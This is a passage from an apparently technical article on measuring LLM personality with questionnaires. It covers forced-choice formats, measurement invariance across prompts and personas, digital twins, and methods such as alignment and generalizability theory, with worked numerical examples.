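| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 2.1 |

*The last column follows from the rating consistency, which is 1 minus the average gap divided by 7.*

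The consistency indices for ratings and forced choice measure different things, so the higher forced-choice values for five of the six models don't by themselves show that forced choice is more consistent. The rating index compares forward- and reverse-keyed items after reverse scoring, so it is low when a model agrees or disagrees with everything. The forced-choice index measures how consistently a model puts two statements in the same order when their positions change. It can't fall below 0.5, the value for a model that always ranks statements in the order shown. Random ranking would give about 0.66, because six random choices usually split unevenly. GLM-4-9B's 0.784 is therefore closer to random ranking than to perfect consistency.

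GPT-4o's rating gap of 1.9 points corresponds to a bias of about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, so Li and colleagues understandably looked for another format. They also varied the temperature and found that forced-choice consistency changed little, except in the two smallest models at temperatures above 0.7. They did not vary the temperature for the ratings, so their results can't support the abstract's claim that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature.

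The traits ranked in a similar order in both formats, with conscientiousness and agreeableness high and neuroticism low. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in forced choice. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower score better reflects the models' real character, since an LLM has no need for social events or friends.

Part of the drop may be arithmetic. The study scored the ranks as +1, 0 and −1 and flipped the sign for reverse-keyed items. When all three statements in a block are desirable, or all three are undesirable, the five trait scores from that block usually satisfy

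A + C + E + O − N = 0

where the letters stand for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and neuroticism. A model that prefers statements about being careful and calm then has to lose points on something else, and extraversion is a likely candidate. Blocks that mix directions break this rule, so the total isn't exactly fixed. Still, a lower extraversion score is weak evidence of lower extraversion when the scoring itself pushes it down.

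### One pair of statements in a Thurstonian model

Thurstonian item response theory avoids fixed totals by modelling how each choice comes about. It assigns every statement a utility, which is how well it fits the respondent, and assumes that the choice depends on the difference between the utilities. For a pair that the respondent compares on a seven-point scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", the version in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* is

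μ_L = a_L θ_L and μ_R = a_R θ_R

η = (μ_R − μ_L) / √2

ln odds(answer ≥ r) = η − κᵣ

Here μ is a statement's utility, a is its discrimination (negative for reverse-keyed statements) and θ is the respondent's level on the trait the statement measures. Each pair has its own thresholds κᵣ. The rating version is the graded response model introduced for DIF tests, with the statement's own utility in place of η.

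The study's inventory pairs "Treat all people equally", an agreeableness item, with "Complete tasks successfully", a conscientiousness item. Suppose the first is on the left with a discrimination of 1.5, the second is on the right with a discrimination of 1.0, and the thresholds run from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 1. For a persona with an agreeableness of 1 and a conscientiousness of 0, the two statements have utilities of 1.5 and 0, which gives η = −1.06. The persona then has a 64% chance of favouring the left statement, a 17% chance of favouring the right one, and a 19% chance of answering "about the same".

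If both traits rise by one unit, the utilities become 3.0 and 1.0, η falls to −1.41, and the chance of favouring the left statement rises to 71%. Unlike a raw score, the model's estimates can reflect the higher level, because the first statement responds more strongly to its trait. The signal is weak, though, since the change shifts the log odds by only 0.35 on the pair, whereas it would shift them by 1.5 and 1.0 on two separate rating items. If the paired statements had equal discriminations, their log odds wouldn't shift at all.

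Whether scores are comparable therefore depends on which pairs the questionnaire contains. Pairs with unequal discriminations provide some information about the overall trait level, but pairs in which one statement indicates a high level and the other a low level provide much more. Someone who prefers "Make friends easily" to "Shirk my duties" is probably high on extraversion, conscientiousness or both. But the first statement is far more desirable than the second, so respondents can again choose the more flattering answer.

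### Nine models told to make a good impression

In the same study, from February 2026, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji tested three GPT-5 models, three Gemini 2.5 models and three Claude 4.5 models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 statements on a nine-point scale, then selected 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points. Separately, each rater model's desirability ratings of 100 trait adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, so people would probably also find the paired statements similarly desirable.

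Each model answered as 50 personas with known target levels on all five traits. It rated the 60 statements one by one and also compared them in pairs. It did both tasks under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to present itself "in the best possible light". For each trait, the researchers calculated d_z, the average shift in score between the instructions divided by the standard deviation of the personas' shifts. They reversed the sign for neuroticism.

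With ratings, scores shifted in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models still shifted noticeably. Okada and colleagues treat an average d_z of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as too large. Most models exceeded 0.5 with ratings but not with pairs. Pairs recovered the personas somewhat less well, but the correlation between estimated and target levels stayed at or above 0.50 for most models.

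Some of this improvement may come from the measure. The researchers point out that the paired version collects 30 answers instead of 60, so its trait estimates are noisier. Noise increases the spread of the shifts, which lowers d_z. For example, if the average shift is 0.5 in both formats but the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.5 with ratings and 1.0 with pairs, d_z falls from 1.0 to 0.5 even though the amount of flattery is the same.

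The choice of pairs raises a more serious problem. If neuroticism is reversed into emotional stability, both statements in each of the 30 pairs describe the same end of their traits, high or low. A persona that becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and stable by the same amount will give almost the same answers as before. The "best possible light" instruction produced a similar profile with ratings. The inventory may show little distortion partly because it barely measures the overall level of a profile. The statistical model also starts from the assumption that traits are centred on zero, which keeps the estimates near zero when the answers carry little information about the level.

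The recovery correlations don't rule out the possibility that the paired scores measure only how each trait differs from the persona's own average. Given the trait correlations used to generate the personas, a perfectly precise questionnaire that measured only those differences would still produce scores that correlate at about 0.74 with the target levels, above the 0.70 that the researchers call strong. A more direct check would compare personas that are high on all five desirable traits with personas that are low on all of them. If the paired scores could barely separate these groups, they would be suitable for describing the shape of a profile but not for ranking models on a single trait.

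Okada and colleagues also fitted one set of item parameters to all nine models and both instructions. This puts the scores on a common scale but assumes measurement invariance instead of testing it.

### Does a statement keep its loading in a pair?

To use a trait to compare answer formats, an analyst needs to know whether a statement measures that trait as well when paired with another statement as when rated alone. The same personas have to answer in both formats under the same instruction. The analyst can then estimate each persona's trait level from the ratings and use the paired answers to measure how strongly the choice of each statement depends on that level.

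For the pair above, discriminations of 1.5 and 1.0 in the ratings predict that η changes by −1.5/√2 = −1.06 per unit of agreeableness and by 1.0/√2 = 0.71 per unit of conscientiousness. The analyst can check this with an ordinal regression of the paired answers on both traits:

- Coefficients of −1.06 and 0.71 mean that both statements kept their loadings.
- Coefficients of −0.53 and 0.35 are both half as large, which suggests that paired answers are noisier in general.
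- Coefficients of −1.06 and 0.35 mean that "Complete tasks successfully" has lost half its loading, while the other statement is unaffected.

In practice the trait levels are estimates, and their noise makes the coefficients too small. Fitting the ratings and pairs in one model with shared traits is better. The analyst first requires all the discriminations in the pairs to be the same multiple of those in the ratings, then lets them differ freely, and compares the fit. For 60 statements, the constrained version has 59 fewer parameters. Okada and colleagues have published data on the same statements in both formats, but their 50 personas per LLM are too few to estimate so many discriminations well, and a few hundred would be more realistic.

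Each statement should also appear with several partners. If its loading changes with the partner, the loading reflects the comparison as much as the statement. For example, "Complete tasks successfully" might look like a statement about ambition next to "Treat all people equally", but like one about reliability next to a statement about creativity. Li and colleagues' five tests have the right layout for this, since each item appears in five different blocks, but six models without personas are too few respondents.

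The intercepts can't be tested in the same way, because the thresholds of a pair describe when one statement is chosen over the other, and no rating threshold corresponds to them. An analyst can link the scales by assuming that a persona has the same trait level in both formats, but can't then test whether the format itself raised or lowered the trait.

### Less distortion in a different measure

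Even a large reduction in flattery doesn't show that two formats measure the same trait, because a questionnaire that returned random numbers would have no flattery either. Recovering the personas rules out random numbers, but the two formats could still measure different traits. If ratings and pairs each correlate at 0.70 with the target, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from about zero to 1, because each could follow a different part of the persona description. Researchers should therefore report the correlation between formats, after allowing for noise. Extraversion from ratings should also correlate more strongly with extraversion from pairs than with the other four traits from pairs.

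*Beyond BFI* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which models sort 5,000 everyday words under "comedy" or "tragedy", scored by how many words they consistently place on each side. The test produced almost no refusals, up to 45% better consistency than the BFI, and scores that correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of texts the models wrote. These are good results for a measure of optimism, but the test clearly measures something different from the BFI, so they don't make it a more reliable measure of extraversion or conscientiousness.

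Agreement with outside variables is better evidence, and *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) reports one such check. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways of handling emotions or rated how likely it was to use each one. In both formats, more conscientious characters were less inclined to show their genuine feelings, with a rank correlation of −0.52 for the ratings. This supports using either format to study how the characters differ. But a correlation stays the same when every character's score rises by the same amount, so the average preference could still depend on the format.

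## Changing the persona the model is asked to adopt

A new persona, unlike a paraphrase, is often meant to change the trait. If a model scores 2.1 on extraversion as a shy librarian and 4.3 as a party host, the questionnaire may be working correctly, as long as the items keep the same relation to the trait, and therefore to each other.

Suppose a researcher adds "works in a library" to every biography, which lowers the personas' extraversion by 0.2. If "Is talkative" has a loading of 0.5, its score should then fall by 0.1. If it falls by 0.6 instead, while most other items fall by as much as their loadings predict, the extra 0.5 is DIF, which arises here because librarians have to keep quiet at work, however extraverted they are.

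A persona description can also change traits it doesn't mention. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without an instruction to be high on one Big Five trait. Another model rated the traits it expressed. The role explained about 42% of the variation in openness ratings, the instruction to be open 25%, and the interaction between them 12%. For neuroticism, the corresponding instruction explained 93%. Because these are ratings of dialogue, they can't show differential item functioning (DIF) in a questionnaire, but they suggest that a role alone can legitimately change a score.

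### Equal averages, different correlations

Averages can also stay the same while the relations between items change. In this constructed example, four personas answer two extraversion items under two framings.

| Persona | "Is talkative", framing A | "Is outgoing", framing A | "Is talkative", framing B | "Is outgoing", framing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
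| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each item has the same mean and spread under both framings, so a table of means would show no change. But the correlation between the two items falls from 1 to 0, so under framing B they no longer share a trait and their average does not measure one.

Researchers who simulate surveys have begun to check whether simulated answers correlate with each other as human answers do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares the correlations between questions in simulated answers with those in the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. For personality, *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) compared the correlations among models' Big Five scores with those from 619,000 human responses. The distance between the two correlation matrices was 2.10 for prompted personalities and 1.55 for a model fine-tuned on examples. With five traits, the typical gap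 per correlation is therefore about 0.47 and 0.35 respectively, which is large. However, the models are now old, and comparing trait scores doesn't show whether the items within each trait still measure the same thing.

### Twins with more or less information

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested the items themselves. A digital twin is a persona based on data about one real person, whose answers the model tries to predict. Zhang and Ma used two existing American datasets. One has 2,058 participants and includes the 44-item BFI. From the other, they used 702 participants who had completed the NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire.

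They gave each model seven different amounts of information about the same people.

| Input | BFI study | NEO-FFI study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics | Demographics |
| 2 | Answers to decision-making tasks | Written memories of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 3 | Demographics and tasks | Demographics and memories |
| 4 | All of these and all other psychological measures | All of these and all other psychological measures |
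| 5 | Input 3 and measures correlating below 0.5 with the Big Five | Demographics, measures correlating below 0.5 and pandemic context |
| 6 | Input 3 and measures correlating above 0.5 | Demographics, measures correlating above 0.5 and pandemic context |
| 7 | Input 3 and measures correlating below 0.3 | Input 3 and pandemic context |

All four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b) predicted people's answers best with the full input. They did nearly as well with only the measures most related to the Big Five.

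### Invariance in a network of items

Zhang and Ma didn't use a factor model. They treated each questionnaire as a network, in which items influence one another directly instead of all depending on a latent trait. Their test has five steps:

1. Estimate a network for each group, with the items as nodes. The link between two items is their partial correlation, which is the correlation left after accounting for all the other items. A penalty called the graphical LASSO sets weak links to zero.
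2. Look for clusters of closely linked items with the walktrap algorithm. It takes short random walks along the links, which tend to stay inside a cluster.
3. Repeat the clustering on many resampled versions of the pooled data. Drop items that land in their usual cluster less than 70% of the time, and continue until the clusters are stable.
4. Compare the clusters with the Big Five. If every item is in the cluster for its own trait, the groups have configural invariance. If some items had to go, it is partial, and if any trait lost more than half of its items, it fails.
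5. Add up the absolute strengths of each item's links within its cluster. This sum is the item's network loading. Then shuffle the labels "human" and "twin" many times to see how large a difference in network loadings arises by chance. Metric invariance requires that no item exceeds this range.

A network loading is not the λ of the factor model, and it can change when λ does not. Take three items with a loading of 0.6, a trait variance of 1 and a residual variance of 0.64. They correlate at 0.36, and each partial correlation is

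(0.36 − 0.36²) / (1 − 0.36²) = 0.26

so each item has a network loading of 0.53, ignoring the penalty. If a model answers less erratically than people and the residual variance falls to 0.36, the correlations rise to 0.50 and the network loading to 0.67. In the factor model, this is a failure of strict invariance only, but the network test counts it as a failure of metric invariance.

Another problem is that absolute values ignore direction. If a tendency to agree links an item to its neighbours in the wrong direction, that item gets the same credit as one that the trait links correctly. A model with a strong response bias could therefore pass.

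Zhang and Ma chose networks partly because twins' answers vary less than people's, and they expected this to make the scalar and strict steps fail automatically. This argument is too strong, because if the twins only differ less in the trait, the intercepts can still be equal in a factor model that allows them a smaller trait variance. The network method does not test intercepts, so even a perfect result would not have justified comparing twins' average scores with people's.

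### Twins compared with people

| Model | BFI: inputs with full configural invariance | NEO-FFI: inputs with full configural invariance | Inputs with full metric invariance, both questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |

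*Comparisons between people and their digital twins*

Most of the other configural results were partial, but two failed outright because the whole agreeableness scale dropped out. These were Qwen on the BFI with only the decision-making tasks and gpt-oss-120b on the NEO-FFI with the full input. The NEO-FFI results are weaker evidence about the models than the zeros suggest, because people's answers to that questionnaire also mixed items from agreeableness, openness and neuroticism.

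No comparison between people and twins reached full metric invariance. On the BFI, more than half of the items had significantly different network loadings, most often in neuroticism and openness. The twins' loadings were often stronger, as we would expect if their answers contain less noise. Zhang and Ma did not distinguish this explanation from a real change in what the items measure. They could do so by fitting a factor model to one trait at a time.

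Fewer than half of the NEO-FFI items differed, which counts as partial metric invariance. This isn't necessarily a better result, because with 702 participants instead of 2,058, a difference has to be about 1.7 times as large to reach significance, and the analysis had already dropped the least stable items.

Better predictions did not solve the problem. Twins can match people's openness scores even when their answers to the openness items relate to each other differently. For example, a regression of political views on openness scores could then give a different slope for twins than for people.

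### One model with different inputs

To find out whether a model's scores are comparable across personas, Zhang and Ma also compared each model with itself under the seven inputs.

These results were better on the BFI, where all four models except gpt-oss-120b generally kept the Big Five clusters. On the NEO-FFI, the inputs shared a common network, but its clusters again mixed traits. The network's loadings differed less between inputs with similar amounts of information, and the differences mainly involved the least informative inputs, such as demographics or pandemic memories alone.

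Demographics give a model little information about personality. The twins of two women with the same age, education and income get nearly the same prompt, so they can differ in extraversion only by chance. Most of the remaining variation comes from what the model associates with age, sex or income. Zhang and Ma give the example of a 65-year-old, whose age may also suggest retirement and particular levels of health and income. If the model lowers the answers about energy but not those about sociability, the two kinds of extraversion item will correlate less strongly than in twins with full profiles.

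A researcher comparing two persona framings should therefore give the model similar amounts of information in both. This makes equal loadings more plausible but doesn't guarantee them, and the researcher still has to test the intercepts. As with GPT-4o-mini's simulated men and women, passing the invariance tests would mean little if the model had ignored the change in persona.

### Answering as a human or as an AI

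Many studies give the model no persona, which leaves it unclear who is supposed to be answering. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Plisiecki and colleagues, compared three prompt framings across 50 models and 45 questionnaires. The neutral prompt told the model only that it was completing a questionnaire. The human-simulation prompt asked for the answers of a "representative, average human being". The LLM-analog prompt told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing corresponds to the human experience in the question.

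The shared component that explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores comes from the neutral prompt. The researchers scored each questionnaire on the main dimension along which the models' answers differed, so the 60 items of the BFI-2 produced one score instead of the usual five trait scores. This choice favours finding a shared component because it sets aside smaller differences within each questionnaire. Still, the shared component explained far more variance than the second component, which explained 12.0%.

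Simulating a human made the models' answers much more alike. The typical variance of an item across models was 61% lower than under the neutral prompt. Some of the largest reductions were in Big Five items, including "Is curious about many different things" and "Is persistent, works until the task is finished". The variance was about 20% higher under the LLM-analog prompt than under the neutral one.

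Plisiecki and colleagues also compared the items' loadings on the main dimension of each questionnaire. Items on which the models' disagreement shrank most under human simulation tended to lose more of their loading. The tendency was weak (rank correlation −0.215 across 1,292 items) and doesn't mean that all loadings fell. The researchers showed that a uniform narrowing of the answers doesn't fully explain the tendency.

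It could still occur even if metric invariance holds. Most of the loadings in the study are for standardised answers, and a standardised loading falls when respondents differ less in the trait. The constructed example below assumes that human simulation cuts the trait variance from 1 to 0.25 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| | Item with a strong loading | Item with a weak loading |
|---|---|---|
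| Unstandardised loading, both framings | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Item variance, neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Item variance, human simulation | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Standardised loading, neutral | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Standardised loading, human simulation | 0.55 | 0.16 |

The first item loses more variance and more of its standardised loading, as in the study, although both items measure the trait exactly as before. Comparing the unstandardised loadings in a multi-group factor analysis would avoid this confusion.

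The trait variance probably shrinks because all 50 models are now describing the same average person. The scores then reflect how each model describes people in general rather than how it describes itself.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the large component partly as a willingness to claim experiences. A model that denies having feelings can still say that a typical person has them, which would explain why human simulation reduces disagreement. To test this interpretation, the researchers had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing any model's answers. An item's relation to the component correlated at 0.23 with its inner-life content and at −0.39 with its social desirability. Both associations remained when the analysis included all six rated properties. Social desirability is therefore at least as good an explanation as claimed experience. For example, persistence, one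 of the items with the largest reductions, is more clearly a desirable quality than an inner experience.

The component still explained 41.3% of the variance when the LLM-analog prompt told every model to answer as itself, so it can't arise only because some models read the neutral prompt as a question about an AI and others as a question about a person. The framing did affect how the models compared with one another. On the items where human simulation most reduced disagreement, the models' rankings under the neutral and LLM-analog prompts correlated at only 0.48.

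### Five factors from the persona descriptions

Personas create a problem of their own for factor analysis. If a description states how extraverted, agreeable and so on a character is, a model can reproduce the five-factor pattern just by following it. Let z be the level of a trait in the description, and suppose that the model answers each item accordingly:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢz + ε

Two items about the same trait then correlate because they both follow the assigned trait level z. Items about different traits correlate only to the extent that the researcher made the levels of those traits correlate. The factor analysis therefore recovers the trait structure that the researcher wrote into the personas.

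*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* drew its personas' trait levels from a human correlation matrix and turned them into descriptions using 52 trait markers. Answers that followed these descriptions would show roughly human correlations among the traits. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) instead made one trait very high or very low in each persona and kept the other four moderate, so the planned correlations among the traits are all zero. The same model could therefore appear to have related traits under the first set of personas and unrelated traits under the second.

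Models follow persona descriptions closely. When *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) wrote trait scores into the prompt, their correlation with the questionnaire scores was close to 1 in most setups. The prompt can also supply the questionnaire answers when an LLM writes the personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that descriptions an LLM wrote from a personality questionnaire closely mirrored some of its items, which the personas then had to answer.

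*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between two scales depends on which one serves as the persona in the prompt and which one the model answers. A sample of people who complete both scales has only one correlation, so the model's correlations partly reflect how it draws inferences from the prompt.

This also weakens invariance tests of wording or format that use such personas. The same description accompanies the original and the reworded items and can impose the same loadings on both. Passing such a test would show that the model follows the description under either wording, but without a persona, the model might still respond differently to the two wordings.

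Some of the structure does come from the models. Serapio-García and colleagues' biographies mentioned foods and jobs rather than trait levels, yet most items loaded on the expected factors in the better models. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by personality, occupation, politics or happiness. All five expressed the Big Five more consistently when the persona was only an occupation than when it specified the traits. One reason is that the models struggled to stay antagonistic or careless when told to. With an occupation, they could rely on stereotypes and their usual pleasant manner.

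### Separating the description from the model

A better design would vary parts of a trait independently. The BFI-2 divides each of the Big Five into three facets, each measured by four items. Extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level, which are correlated in people. A researcher can remove this correlation from the personas by drawing all 15 facet levels independently at random, which produces characters who are sociable but timid, or assertive but lethargic.

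| Persona descriptions | Answers that only follow the description | Answers in which the model adds its own links |
|---|---|---|
| Facets go together as in people | Five factors | Five factors |
| All 15 facets vary independently | Facets of a trait are uncorrelated | Facets of a trait still correlate |
| As above, but with one facet left out | The missing facet is unrelated to the others | The missing facet follows the rest of its trait |

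The usual persona, in the first row, can't distinguish the two explanations. The second row can, but a model that follows instructions well may suppress its own links. Leaving a facet out of the persona avoids this problem, because the model has to supply that facet itself. If personas described as sociable and energetic also score as assertive, the link can't be a restatement of the prompt.

With 300 personas, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.06, so a modest correlation of 0.2 would be distinguishable from zero. The researcher needs to give the model only the four items for the omitted facet. Omitting each of the 15 facets in turn takes 300 × 15 × 4 = 18,000 answers per model. Running the design with two wordings of the items would show whether the model's correlations hold across both.

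These links would show how the model expects human traits to go together, but not whether LLMs themselves differ along the Big Five. Contreras analysed 25 models without personas, using items about chatbot behaviour, and found five factors that did not match the Big Five. None of the 25 correlations between these factors and the Big Five was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the largest was 0.53. With only 25 models, the largest had to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a substantial overlap.

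## Repairing, averaging and reporting a score that shifts

The step at which an invariance test fails determines what an analyst can still report. If the configural model fails, the trait scores are not comparable between the conditions. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that, for human groups, this failure means either that the questionnaire measures different things in the two groups or that different items measure the same thing. Adjusting intercepts repairs neither problem, but a larger or more varied set of personas might, if the original set was too small or too uniform for the model to fit.

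A narrower scale may also work. The four sociability items of the BFI-2 might form one factor under both prompts even if the 12 extraversion items do not. The analyst can test those four on new answers and, if they pass, report sociability instead of extraversion. Zhicheng Lin likewise recommends renaming or refining a construct that fails validation. If no scale passes, the analyst can still report that the average rating of "Is talkative" rose from 3.1 to 3.6, but not that the model became more extraverted.

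### When a few items fail

Partial invariance keeps the loadings and intercepts equal for the items that pass and lets the others differ, so the trait difference depends only on the items that passed. A common rule requires at least two such items per trait. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* kept only two intercepts equal on one of its scales and cited a simulation in which up to 80% of the items could differ without biasing the result.

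Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013), in *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, used simulated data to compare how several models estimate the trait difference between two groups. Each dataset had four items and 500 respondents per group, and the true difference was 0.50. The last column shows approximate invariance, which allows every intercept to differ slightly between groups.

| Simulated change in the intercepts | All intercepts equal | Changed intercepts free | Approximate invariance |
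|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Two items, by 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Two items, by 1.0 | 2.37 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| All four items, by 0.02 | 0.54 | – | 0.54 |
| All four items, by 0.2 | 0.88 | – | 0.86 |

*Average estimated trait difference. If all four items have changed, no unchanged item remains for a partial model.*

Two faulty items out of four can make a difference look almost five times as large as it is. The error exceeds the intercept shift because a shift in an item with a loading below 1 looks like a larger shift in the trait. The partial model recovers the true value, but in the simulation the items to free were already known. A real analyst has to find them with DIF tests, and any mistake affects the score. One safeguard is to flag the items using half of the personas and estimate the trait difference from the other half.

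Dropping the faulty items is simpler than fitting a partial model. Suppose a new instruction raises the trait by 0.4 units on a ten-item scale with loadings of 0.5, and also raises the intercepts of two items by 0.6 points each. The average of all ten items rises by 0.32 points, but the average of the other eight rises by only 0.20, which is the rise due to the trait (0.4 × 0.5). A partial model also recovers the 0.4-unit increase, and it keeps the two faulty items to help rank personas within each condition.

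Dropping items can also unbalance the keying. If the scale had five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, and both faulty items are reverse-keyed, dropping them leaves five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed, so a quarter of the response bias enters the score. For a model with a bias of 0.8, that adds 0.2 points, as much as the real change.

The report should give the result with and without the adjustment. *Mental Health Disparities Mediating Increased Risky Sexual Behavior in Sexual Minorities* follows advice from the methodologists Putnick and Bornstein to fit both the fully and the partially invariant model and check whether the conclusion changes. In the example above, the adjustment does not change the direction of the result, but it removes more than a third of the apparent increase.

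### When many items differ slightly

If eight of ten intercepts differ a little, a partial model has almost nothing left to rely on. Approximate invariance replaces the requirement that each difference be zero with a prior distribution, an assumption about which differences are plausible before seeing the data:

τᵢB − τᵢA ~ N(0, σ²)

With σ² = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, so under the model, 95% of the differences should lie within about 0.2 points of zero. Each item's estimate is a compromise between this assumption and the data.

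The results depend heavily on the choice of σ². In the simulation without any changed items, a variance of 0.5 gave an average trait difference of 0.04 instead of 0.50, because the intercepts were so free to vary that they could absorb the change in the trait. According to *Approximate Measurement Invariance*, a small variance makes large differences harder to detect, because the prior pulls a strongly deviating group toward the others.

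Van de Schoot and colleagues recommend approximate invariance for many small differences, but their table offers little support for this. With four shifts of 0.02, the method did no better than assuming that all intercepts were equal, probably because the shifts all went in the same direction, which looks like a change in the trait. The method is better suited to paraphrases that make some items slightly easier to agree with and others slightly harder, so that the shifts roughly cancel.

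Alignment is an alternative for comparing many conditions. With 25 prompts, each item has 300 pairs of prompts to compare, too many to adjust by hand. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, start from the configural model, which gives each condition its own loadings λ₀ and intercepts τ₀ on a trait with mean 0 and variance 1. For any other trait mean α and variance ψ, the following values fit the data exactly as well:

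λ₁ = λ₀ / √ψ

τ₁ = τ₀ − αλ₀ / √ψ

The method finds the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across conditions. The penalty for each remaining difference is roughly the square root of its size, so four differences of 0.25 have a total penalty of 4 × 0.5 = 2, while a single difference of 1 has a penalty of only 1. The solution therefore tends to have a few large differences and many tiny ones.

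For example, suppose scores on five items, each with a loading of 1, rise by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 under a new prompt. A trait increase of 0.2 leaves differences of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, for a loss of about 1.15. The average increase of 0.36 leaves a difference on every item and gives a loss of 2.18, so alignment selects 0.2.

Muthén and Asparouhov suggest trusting an alignment result if at most 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ significantly, and running a simulation otherwise. In their comparison of 28 national samples on a civics test, 22% did. Yang and Ma, who used alignment after their survey on trust in scientists failed the scalar step, also required an R² above 0.90, meaning that differences in the trait can explain more than 90% of the variation in the original loadings and intercepts.

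Alignment fails if most items change by the same amount, because it then treats the changed items as unbiased. New instructions to an LLM can easily cause such a shift. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a competing method, says that alignment does not directly estimate the DIF of each item and needs a stricter assumption about how few items differ. Like the standard DIF tests, alignment in its usual form assumes that each condition has different respondents.

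### When response bias dominates

None of these methods removes a tendency to agree from a scale whose items are all forward-keyed. The scale needs reverse-keyed items, ideally as many as forward-keyed ones. If it has fewer, the scorer can average the forward-keyed answers and the flipped reverse-keyed answers separately, then take the mean of the two averages. This is the half-difference estimate used earlier to separate trait from bias.

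With seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, the ordinary score contains 40% of the bias, or 0.32 points for a model with a bias of 0.8. Weighting the two sets of items equally removes the bias completely but makes the score slightly noisier, because three items now carry half the weight. If each answer has a noise standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.35.

Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier repair, reversing the answer scale on half of the items and leaving the statements unchanged, but nobody has tested it. It should cancel a bias toward high numbers, which would raise the score on half of the items and lower it on the others. A bias toward agreement would remain, because the model will agree under either numbering, and a scale of forward-keyed items will still overstate the trait.

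Balancing can also leave little to report. If the models differed only in bias, their balanced scores will differ only by noise and should not be used to rank the models.

### What averaging over prompts removes

Once the items have passed, the score may still depend somewhat on the prompt. Generalizability theory splits this variation into its sources. For several models that all answer under the same prompts,

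score = overall mean + model + prompt + model × prompt + residual

The prompt term is a shift shared by all models, and the model × prompt term is the extra shift for a particular model. The residual is variation between repeated runs. A mixed-effects regression can estimate the variance of each term, called a variance component.

Suppose that prompts shift a model's score on a 1-to-5 scale with a standard deviation of 0.30, and that nothing else varies. A score from one prompt then has a standard error of 0.30. Averaging over nine prompts with independent effects reduces it to 0.30/√9 = 0.10. If the nine prompts are close variants of one another and their effects correlate at 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.22. Running one prompt nine times leaves it at 0.30.

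For a comparison between models A and B under the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other gives

A − B = (model A − model B) + (interaction A − interaction B) + (residual A − residual B)

The shared prompt effect has dropped out. If a prompt raises both scores by 0.3, the difference stays the same, but if it raises only A's score by 0.3, the difference changes by 0.3. With n prompts and r runs of each, the error variances are

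one model's score: σ²_prompt/n + σ²_interaction/n + σ²_residual/(nr)

difference between two models: 2 × [σ²_interaction/n + σ²_residual/(nr)]

| Design | Error of one model's score | Error of the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 9 prompts, 1 run each | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 9 prompts, 11 runs each | 0.11 | 0.08 |

*Standard errors in points, for standard deviations of 0.30 (prompt), 0.15 (model × prompt) and 0.20 (residual)*

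Nine answers per item from nine prompts give a more precise score than a hundred from one prompt. Giving both models the same prompts also reduces the error in the difference between their scores. If each model had its own single prompt, that error would be 0.48 after 100 runs instead of 0.21.

Psychometricians summarise such designs with two coefficients, both of which divide the variance between models by that variance plus error variance. The generalizability coefficient includes only errors that can change the order of the models, while the dependability coefficient also includes the shared prompt effect. If the models differ with a standard deviation of 0.25, one prompt with 100 runs gives a generalizability of 0.73 but a dependability of 0.36. The scores could rank the models tolerably but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model's score exceeds 3.5. Nine prompts with 11 runs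 each raise the coefficients to 0.96 and 0.83.

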